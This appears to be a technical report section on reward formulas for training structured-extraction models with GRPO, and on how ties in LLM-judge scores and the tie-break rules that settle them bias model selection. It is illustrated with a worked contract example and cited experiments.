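reward = precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage)

The full reward also adds a bonus for retrieving evidence and subtracts points for breaking rules. The new formula replaced F1 because F1 gives no credit for an accurate answer that includes none of the operator's claims, and little incentive for accuracy when coverage is low. A small gain in coverage raises F1 by (precision ÷ coverage)² times as much as an equal gain in precision. With precision at 0.5 and coverage at 0.1, that is 25 times as much. Under the new formula, the two gains raise the reward by about the same amount.

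With the retrieval bonus and rule penalty unchanged, the new formula lowered the hallucination rate from 17.2% to 12.3%. The share of needs addressed rose by 1.4 percentage points, and text answers fell by 1.6.

In the contract example, the new formula gives A 0.825, B 0.80 and C 0.798, so A ranks first instead of B. The formula also changes the break-even confidence for filling another field. The table assumes that the contract states eight values and that every value returned so far is correct.

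| Right values so far | Break-even under F1 | Break-even under the new formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 69% |
| 4 | 33% | 60% |
| 6 | 43% | 57% |

F1 is most lenient toward guesses when a record is nearly empty, which is likely to be early in training, while the new formula is strictest then. For extraction, the new formula would also need a rule for empty records, whose precision is 0 ÷ 0. If the program treats that as perfect precision, an empty record earns 0.3. Stoianov and colleagues reduce the precision credit for responses that make no factual claims.

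They then replaced the general rule penalty with deductions for missing the customer's need and for specific mistakes that human reviewers had found, such as confusing the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. Hallucinations fell from 12.3% to 8.1% while text answers rose from 78.2% to 89.3%, so more precise penalties don't necessarily make a model withhold more answers.

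In a live test, the final system closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the company's earlier bot. Reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of the new system's conversations. But the test compared complete systems, so it doesn't isolate the reward's contribution. The offline hallucination rates also depend on the judge. GPT-5.5 flagged 8.6% of the final model's answers, while two judges from other companies flagged 1.5% and 1.7%. All four judges tested still ranked the final model ahead of a model trained to imitate GPT-5.5's answers.

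### When models learn to withhold answers

A penalty for wrong answers can also teach a model to answer too rarely. *TruthRL* (2025) uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. During training, abstentions rose steadily on one group of questions and fell on another, so this reward doesn't teach a model to abstain everywhere.

The arithmetic of GRPO shows when abstaining pays. If a wrong answer loses c points, an abstention scores above the group's average when

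c × number of wrong answers > number of right answers

Training reinforces abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones if c = 1, but can do so even when most answers are right if c = 9. Suppose a model processes the same contract eight times and gives the right price six times, a wrong price once and null once. With c = 9, the average reward for the price field is (6 − 9) ÷ 8, or −0.375, so the null, which scores 0, has a positive advantage. Six of the seven non-null answers are right, or 86%, which is below the break-even confidence of 90% for a penalty of 9. At a target of 85%, the three-valued scale in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* has the same effect under GRPO as a penalty of about 5.7.

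Withholding may be hard to reverse. Once all eight outputs leave the price empty, the price field creates no difference in reward between them, so the reward no longer encourages the model to fill it. A heavy penalty early in training, when a model makes many mistakes, could therefore cause omissions that continue past the point when the model would have learned to find the value. Raising the penalty gradually might prevent this.

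### Rewards built for extraction

Godoy (2025), in *Extract-0*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fill JSON schemas, first on 280,128 synthetic examples and then with 248 steps of GRPO. The reward was the average similarity between the returned and expected values across all expected fields. A record scored zero if it wasn't valid JSON or lacked a required field.

| Stage | Average reward | Valid JSON |
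|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.232 | 42.7% |
| After learning from examples | 0.507 | 79.9% |
| After GRPO | 0.573 | 89.0% |

If all the zeros came from invalid JSON, valid records averaged 0.63 before GRPO and 0.64 after. Almost all the improvement from GRPO would then have come from producing valid JSON more often, not from extracting better values. The final score was higher than GPT-4.1's 0.457, but the test used the same scoring formula and the same source of synthetic examples as training. Godoy doesn't compare this reward with any other, so we can't tell from the results whether a fabrication penalty would have helped.

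The similarity measure penalizes wrong dates only lightly. A date's score halves for every 365 days of error, so output C's effective date, which is 29 days early, would still earn about 0.95. Giving a record zero when a required field is missing is also risky. If null counts as missing, this rule rewards a model for inventing a value for any required field it can't find, because a null would lose credit for the whole record. A schema can avoid this by making such fields optional or by accepting an explicit "not stated".

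Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, use separate rewards for different kinds of error. Their task is event extraction, in which a model finds events such as attacks in a text and fills in details, called arguments, such as the attacker and the place. A variant of GRPO trains a 7-billion-parameter model with six rewards:

- Validity is 1 if a program can parse the output and 0 otherwise.
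- Extraction accuracy combines F1 scores for finding and classifying events and their arguments.
- Groundedness is the share of returned text that appears word for word in the source, averaged over events and arguments.
- Over-generation is 1 − (extra events and arguments ÷ the number in the reference), with a minimum of 0.
- Coverage compares the number of events and arguments returned with the number in the reference. It doesn't check whether they are right.
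- Span precision gives partial credit for a value that includes too many words.

The training program normalizes each reward within its group before adding them. This prevents a reward with widely varying scores from dominating, but it also gives every reward the same influence on the total, however important it is. Applying four of the rewards to the fields in the contract example shows why that matters:

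| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.857 | 0.889 | 0.875 |
| Groundedness | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Over-generation | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Coverage | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total after normalizing | −1.27 | −0.95 | +2.22 |

C wins easily because only F1 penalizes its wrong date. C gives the signing date, which passes the groundedness check because it appears in the contract, and C returns the right number of values. B's invented liability cap also passes the groundedness check, because it equals the price, which is in the contract. A correct date fails this check if the schema requires a format such as 2026-04-01 and the contract has "April 1, 2026".

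On seven datasets, the average score was 27.36 out of 100 with only the validity and accuracy rewards. Adding any one of the other four rewards raised it to between 28.45 and 28.99, and using all six raised it to 30.79. About 94% of the gain from using all six rewards came from two datasets, on drug side effects and news, while scores fell on two others.

The benefit of the extra rewards also depended on a change to the prompts. Normally, every output in a group comes from the same prompt, but Adjali and colleagues gave the model a different set of irrelevant event types to ignore for each output, so that the scores would differ more. Without this change, the model trained with the full set of rewards scored 22.54, slightly below the 23.56 for validity and accuracy rewards alone.

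Compared with the two basic rewards, every larger set reduced extra arguments, by 2,086 to 3,917, but increased missing ones, by 430 to 2,422. Groundedness caused the largest increase in missing arguments, which is consistent with its formula. It averages over only the arguments the model returns, so one certain argument can earn as much as ten. With all six rewards, missing arguments rose by 956. Adjali and colleagues suggest that changing the training in stages might balance the two kinds of error better.

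### From long answers to fixed schemas

A fixed schema leaves a model less room for padding than a long answer, where it can always add another paragraph. In the contract example, the model can fabricate at most two values, because only two fields should be empty. A tax return with more than 1,300 fields may give it hundreds of chances to fabricate. Lists have no natural limit, and free-text fields can hold invented details alongside a correct answer.

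Padding a schema also does more harm per added item than lengthening an answer. Mahmoud and colleagues found that longer answers contained more false claims but did not have a higher error rate, so many of the added claims were true. In extraction, every value added to a field that should be empty is false.

Godoy scores a list by doubling the total similarity of its matched items and dividing by the combined length of the extracted and reference lists. If a contract schedules ten payments and a model returns eight of them perfectly, the score is 16 ÷ 18, or 0.89. If it returns all ten and adds two invented payments that match nothing, the score is 20 ÷ 22, or 0.91. Inventing two payments therefore lowers the score slightly less than omitting two.

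The imbalance between presence-based and absence-based criteria is easier to correct in schema-based extraction than in a long answer. A rubric that only gives a point for each right value is entirely presence-based. The schema already lists every single-valued field where a fabrication could occur, so crediting correct nulls covers all of them. The inflated scores that worried Chinchor and Sundheim matter less under GRPO, because all outputs in a group come from the same document.

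A program can detect empty fields, so judges should also give credit for missing content less often. They may still accept a related value instead of the correct one, particularly for fields such as dates, where a contract may contain several plausible values.

If a reference answer contains a value from other company records, as Bayer's sometimes did, the reward trains the model to guess values that the document doesn't state. When Stoianov and colleagues removed unverified claims from the coverage target, hallucinations fell from 39.1% to 32.5%, but the agent also addressed fewer needs. The equivalent in extraction is to change the expected value to null when the document doesn't support it.

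The training score is a poor guide to when to stop training. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it peaked at or near the end, but in the runs with the weak judge, the panel's score had peaked much earlier. F1 on separate test documents can also hide a change in the kinds of error the model makes. In Adjali and colleagues' experiment, adding the groundedness reward raised the average score from 27.36 to 28.73, but the model missed 2,422 more arguments. Counting wrong, fabricated and omitted values separately would show such a change during training.

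## Ties and the rules that break them

The last line of the specimen rubric, "If two outputs are equal, prefer the fuller one", applies only when scores tie, but ties are common. In recent experiments on tables and chat answers, judges gave equal scores to 38–67% of the pairs they graded.

### Why scores tie

Extraction scores are mostly counts, so ties are common. Suppose two models each have a 90% chance of getting any field right, independently of each other. On a ten-field schema, they get the same number right 31% of the time. At 95% per field, that rises to 46%, so ties become more common as models improve. Ties are rarer on longer schemas, at about 5% for 369 fields with 90% accuracy per field. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult fields, which makes ties more likely than these figures suggest.

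Penalties create more ties because a mistake can cancel a gain. With a penalty of 1 per bad value, outputs A, B and C all score 6, although they disagree on five of the contract's ten fields.

A judge with a wide scale may use only a few of the available scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100, but used only about 20 different scores. About 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, compared with 16% under the reference scores. If GPT-5 had used its 20 scores equally often and independently, only 5% of pairs would have tied, so its scores for each prompt must have clustered on a few values.

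Picking the highest-scoring answer, with ties broken at random, captured 21.0% of the possible gain over a random choice, where 100% means always picking the best answer. For example, if four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives all four the same score, the random pick is worth 0.74 on average and captures none of the gain. Even when two scores differed, the better answer had the higher one only 68% of the time.

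The paper also reports that the best and second-best scores were tied for 99% of prompts in a subsample of 500.

The evidence closest to extraction comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026). Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted images of tables into HTML, then judged and revised its own output seven times. The judge saw the image but no reference answer. A program measured how closely each version matched the correct table, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge gave tied scores to 49.1% of pairs of differing versions on FinTabNet, a set of tables from companies' annual reports, and to 37.5% on the more varied OmniDocBench. Even when the program's scores differed by at least 0.05, 42.2% and 23.6% of pairs tied, respectively.

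### Keeping the first in the list

Many programs break ties by a rule nobody chose. Python's max function, for example, returns the first of several equal items, so a script that uses it to pick the best record favors the model listed first.

Suppose a developer compares two extraction models, X and Y. X scores higher on 20% of documents, Y scores higher on 20%, and they tie on 60%. If the script breaks ties by keeping whichever record is listed first, X appears to win 80% of the time when X is listed first and 20% when Y is. Splitting the ties equally gives X 50%, which better reflects the judge's verdicts.

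Kim's results show how this can make a judge look useful. The table gives the average change in quality from the first version of each extracted table to its highest-scoring version, under three tie-break rules. The last row gives the change when one of the eight versions is picked at random, without using the judge.

| Rule | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the earliest tied version | −0.0062 | +0.0072 |
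| Keep the latest tied version | −0.0179 | +0.0052 |
| Pick a tied version at random | −0.0138 | +0.0056 |
| Ignore the judge | −0.0143 | +0.0026 |

On FinTabNet, selecting by the same scores did better than random selection under the first rule, worse under the second and not significantly differently under the third. Quality tended to fall with each revision, so a rule that keeps early versions does well even if the scores are meaningless. A statistical test could not distinguish the result under the earliest-version rule from what uninformative scores would give. Always keeping the first version, without a judge, would have done better than any of the three rules.

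Kim therefore counts a judge as reliably better than chance only if it beats random selection on both datasets under every tie-break rule. No judge in the main experiment met this standard. In a smaller test on 100 tables, the judge beat random selection under all three rules for one model, whose output started out poor and had more room to improve.

Knowledge graph researchers found a more extreme case several years earlier. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "Paris, capital of, France". To test whether a model can fill in a missing part, an evaluation program has it score every possible answer and records the rank of the right one. The usual measure is the average of 1 divided by that rank. Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* that several evaluation programs ranked the right answer above any others with the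 same score. A model that gave every answer the same score would therefore have received a perfect result.

This flaw greatly inflated some published results. One method, CapsE, gave an average of 197 wrong answers the same score as the right one. It scored 0.511 when the program placed the right answer first among the tied answers, 0.150 when placement was random and 0.134 when the right answer came last. An older method, ConvE, almost never produced ties and scored 0.324 whether the right answer came first or last, so CapsE beat it only under the first rule. Sun and colleagues recommended random placement, which gave nearly the same results with five different random seeds. *MLMLM* (2020), which presents another method for the same task, adopted their rule.

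An extraction pipeline could have the same flaw if it keeps several candidate values for each field. If three dates tie for the top score and the evaluation counts the field as right because one of them matches the reference, the pipeline gets credit without having selected a date.

### A chain nobody justified

Many rubrics settle ties with a further criterion, and sometimes with several in sequence. The specimen's criterion is fullness, but other reasonable-sounding ones give different winners for the contract:

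| Tie-break rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| More filled fields | B |
| More right values | B |
| Fewer wrong or fabricated values | A |
| Fewer fabricated values, then fewer wrong values | A |
| Fewer fabricated values, then more right values | C |

A tie-break that favors the fuller record selects B under either meaning of "fuller". But B has the lowest correctness of the three, 0.80, so the tie-break in the rubric's last line contradicts the priority set in its first. A tie-break that favors the record with fewer unsupported values selects A, provided that C's misplaced date counts as unsupported. If only fabrications count, A and C still tie, and the judge must apply the next criterion.

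This conflict extends beyond the example. Suppose two records have the same total, with a penalty of c for each bad value and no points for empty fields. If one has more right values, it must also have more bad ones, or its total would be higher. Its additional values include c right ones for every bad one, so the share that is right is c/(1 + c), the break-even confidence. If the tied total is above zero, this share is lower than the shorter record's correctness, so the fuller record has lower correctness overall.

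Here, breaking ties in favor of the fuller record has the same effect as setting the penalty slightly below 1, and breaking them in favor of fewer bad values is like setting it slightly above 1. A rubric writer with a reason to prefer either rule can change the penalty itself, where other people will see it.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* provides some evidence on using fullness to break ties between chat answers. It tested a statistical adjustment to five judges' scores that took each answer's length into account, which broke many ties. The share of the possible gain captured rose by 2.6 percentage points on average. But among pairs with unequal scores, the share in the right order fell by 3.7 points, because longer answers weren't consistently better. An extra field in a record is easier to check than an extra paragraph, but it isn't more likely to be right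 just because the model filled it.

### Forcing the judge to choose

A pairwise judge that can't declare a tie has to pick a winner even when it can't tell two outputs apart, and its choice may then depend on the order in which it sees them. One way to detect this is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on passages retrieved for search queries. The models had to choose the more relevant of two passages that human assessors had placed in different classes, and they judged each pair in both orders. Between 24% and 45% of pairs received contradictory verdicts, depending on the model and dataset. Even when one passage was in the best class and the other was irrelevant, nearly a third of pairs received contradictory verdicts.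 When a model gave the same verdict in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time.

When Qwen-3-8B judged each pair of passages in both orders, it picked the better passage both times for 50.6% of pairs in one dataset, picked the worse one both times for 4.0%, and changed its pick with the order for 45.4%. If a developer shows each pair only once and the changed picks all come from a bias toward the first passage, the judge's accuracy is 96% when the better passage always comes first and 51% when it always comes second. Randomizing the order gives about 73%, but the developer still can't tell which verdicts depended on the order.

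The judge's confidence doesn't identify the contradictory cases either. In about 75% of them, the models assigned a probability above 0.95 to their choice in both orders. Yu and colleagues tested only small models, so the rates may be lower for stronger judges. A tie option helps only if the judge uses it when it should, so it's still worth checking both orders.

### When ties are harmless

A tie-break rule can't change a win rate by more than the share of ties. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that 28 of 3,000 items in its datasets had two equally popular human labels. Which label counted as correct depended on the order in which a Python program had inserted them, and the dataset's documentation didn't mention this. Switching all 28 to the other label changed the measured accuracy of a panel of judges by at most 0.7 percentage points.

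Frequent ties may also matter little if the result is a complete ranking. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, ranked households that needed homelessness services by their scores on official vulnerability questionnaires. Many households tied, so the researchers broke the ties at random ten times for each questionnaire. Any two of the resulting rankings had a correlation above 0.98, where 1 means identical.

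But two highly correlated rankings can still select very different items at a cutoff. Suppose 300 households are spread evenly over ten scores, and two rankings break the ties at random. Their correlation is about 0.99. If there is housing for only 15 households, all 15 come from the 30 with the top score, and the two rankings agree on only about half of them. Picking the best of several extractions is similar, because only the top place matters.

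Ties between identical records are harmless because it makes no difference which one the program keeps. A useful tie rate therefore leaves them out, as Kim's does.

### Comparing the remedies

The table applies the simplest rules to the two constructed examples. The middle column gives X's win rate against Y.

| Rule | X against Y | Three-way tie |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first listed | 80% | A |
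| Keep the last listed | 20% | C |
| Report ties | 20% won, 20% lost, 60% tied | no winner |
| Split the credit | 50% | one-third each |
| Seeded random choice | about 50% | A, B or C with equal chance |

A comparison of two systems is more informative if it reports how often they tie. When each tie counts as half a win for both systems, a win rate of 50% could mean that they always tie or that each wins half the time, and these call for different decisions. Dropping the ties is riskier because it can exaggerate a small difference. If X wins on 10% of documents, Y wins on 5% and they tie on 85%, X's win rate is 67% without the ties and 52.5% with ties counted as half wins.

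Splitting credit gives a single number that doesn't depend on the order of the list. The equivalent for ranks is the expected rank, which *A Comparative Study of Distributional and Symbolic Paradigms for Relational Learning* (2018) defines as the average of the first and last places among the tied answers. But the averaging should match the measure. If the measure is reciprocal rank, two answers tied for first have an expected rank of 1.5, which gives a score of 1/1.5, or 0.67. Placing them in random order would give an average score of 0.75, the mean of 1 and 1/2.

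A random choice is fair on average but adds noise. With 100 documents and 60 ties, X's win rate has a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points, so one run could easily give 45% and another 55%. With 10,000 documents and the same share of ties, the standard deviation is 0.4 points. A fixed seed makes the result reproducible but no more accurate. Split credit is therefore better for evaluation. Random choice is more useful when a pipeline must return one record and there is no reason to prefer any of them.

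Unlike chat answers, tied extraction records can also be combined field by field. In the contract example, two of the three outputs have the right effective date, expiry date and payment term, and two correctly leave the notice period and liability cap empty, so a majority vote on each field produces a perfect record. This works only because no two outputs make the same mistake.

#### Finer scores

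A finer scale reduces ties only if the judge uses the extra points. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared scales of 9 and 99 points on pairs of chat answers. The finer scale lowered the tie rate from 35% to 24% with Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 17% to 20% with GPT-4o.

The model's probabilities contain more information than the score it returns. Suppose a judge gives one record a 60% chance of deserving 4 points and a 40% chance of deserving 5, and gives another a 60% chance of 4 and a 40% chance of 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. With GPT-4o, comparing such averages picked the better answer in 72% of the pairs that tied on the 9-point scale. Overall accuracy, with half credit for ties, rose from 84.0% to 88.0%. The ties account for 3.7 of those 4 percentage points, because the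 judge got 72% of them right instead of receiving half credit.

The advantage was smaller when the judge wrote out its reasoning first, because it then put nearly all the probability on one score. Some providers also don't expose these probabilities. An alternative is to average repeated scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, averaging five scores per answer reduced the rate of ties for the top score from 99% to 29% and raised the share of correct picks from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers when their scores were close gave 87% of that improvement for 23% of the extra cost.

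*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) also uses probabilities for pairwise verdicts. The judge compares the two answers in both orders, and a program adds the probabilities of each outcome. If the first order gives X a probability of 0.55 and Y 0.40, and the second gives X 0.20 and Y 0.75, Y wins by 1.15 to 0.75. With GPT-4o, agreement with human-checked preferences rose from 78.7% to 81.5%, and the share of four-answer sets with contradictory verdicts, such as circular preferences, fell from 11.7% to 2.8%. The older method recorded a tie whenever the two orders disagreed, and the test counted every tie as wrong, so some of the gain in agreement may come from declaring fewer ties.

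The results from Yu and colleagues suggest a limit to this method. If a judge gives X 0.97 in one order and Y 0.98 in the other, X's sum is 0.99 and Y's is 1.01, so Y wins by only 0.02. *TrustJudge* recommends that the program still declare a tie when the difference is within a small tolerance. But with a tolerance, as with Tversky's threshold rule, X can tie with Y and Y with Z while X beats Z.

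Finer scores don't guarantee better rankings. Two other judges that Kim tested tied on only 6.4% and 12.7% of pairs, but their rankings had almost no correlation with quality, or a negative one. When a program does the scoring, finer scores can come from the schema instead. If the contract's effective date is worth 1.5 points instead of 1, A and B rise to 6.5 and C stays at 6. If the penalty for an invented liability cap also rises from 1 point to 2, B falls to 5.5 and A wins. Users can check the preference behind each change.

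#### A pairwise second round

Comparing tied outputs directly can reveal differences that separate scores miss. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 matched pairs of chat answers. Pairwise judging reduced the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible gain captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both percentages are somewhat inflated because 500 pairs included a deliberately bad answer. On 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed, the judge nearly always picked a winner, and 78.5% of those picks were right.

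The improvement didn't carry over to choosing among four answers. When the judge compared every pair of the four, the share of the gain captured fell from 26.2% to 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% with GPT-5, while using more than twice as many tokens. These tests had only 100 and 40 prompts, but the results are a reason to test a second round on the actual task before adopting it. Pairwise judging didn't beat random selection in Kim's table experiment either. When Kim repeated the knockout tournament on 40 tables with four different seeds, the same version won every time for only about a fifth of the tables.

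Combining the two kinds of judgment worked better in a large retrieval experiment. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge rank documents for each search query by comparing them in groups of ten. The judge also answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, which made scores comparable between queries. The questions alone left many documents tied. Three other LLM judges compared the top ten documents from the full method with the top ten from the questions alone. On queries where they had a preference, they chose the full method 81% to 99% of the time, depending on the judge and dataset. But the questions alone distinguished about as many pairs of search systems, so a second round of judging may be unnecessary if the goal is an average over many documents.

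Schmidt and colleagues also checked how large a score difference had to be to be meaningful. When two systems' scores on a query differed by less than 0.02, the higher-scoring system matched human annotators' verdict in 47% of cases, which is about chance. When the scores differed by at least 0.20, it matched in 97%. The researchers therefore treat differences below 0.02 as ties. A developer with human-checked extractions could find a suitable threshold in the same way.

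#### A chain with reasons

A chain of tie-breaking criteria is the best choice when users can explain its order. Because the payment system acts on records without review, its users have a clear reason to prefer fewer bad values, and the specimen's last line could become: "If two totals are equal, prefer the record with fewer wrong or fabricated values. If those are equal too, report a tie."

Adding "then prefer more right values" would have no effect under the simple scoring rule, because two records with the same total and the same number of bad values must have the same number of right ones. A useful third criterion has to depend on something the total leaves out, such as which fields are wrong. For example, a mistake in the price could count as worse than one in the title.

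The order of the tie-breaking rules can also be tested by reversing it. If the winner changes for only a few documents, the order needs little further thought. If the overall result changes, the people who will use the records should choose the order.

### Equal scores in training

GRPO doesn't need a tie-break rule, because outputs with equal scores get equal advantages. But the model learns nothing from groups in which every output ties, and these groups can use up much of the computation. With pass/fail scoring and eight outputs per group, every output passes in 43% of groups when the model's pass rate is 90%, and in 92% of groups when it is 99%.

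Adding a tie-breaker to the reward can do more harm than leaving the tie. Suppose a developer adds 0.001 points for each filled field, expecting this to matter only when scores are equal. A, B and C then score 6.006, 6.010 and 6.008. GRPO normalizes these scores into advantages of −1.22, +1.22 and 0, so training reinforces B's two fabrications and discourages A's caution.

Finer judge scores carry a similar risk, because GRPO magnifies a difference of 0.001 whether it reflects quality or noise, but they can still help if they contain real information. *TrustJudge* used judges' scores to choose pairs of better and worse answers, then trained models on those pairs with direct preference optimization rather than GRPO. With average scores on a 100-point scale instead of plain scores on a 5-point scale, the win rate of the trained Llama-3.1-8B rose from 20.9% to 24.2%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from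 15.1% to 18.8%. These were chat models, and the comparison changed both the scale and the averaging.

For GRPO, a developer could have the judge score the same record several times to see how much its scores vary. The developer could then treat score differences within a group as ties if they are smaller than this variation, before calculating the advantages.
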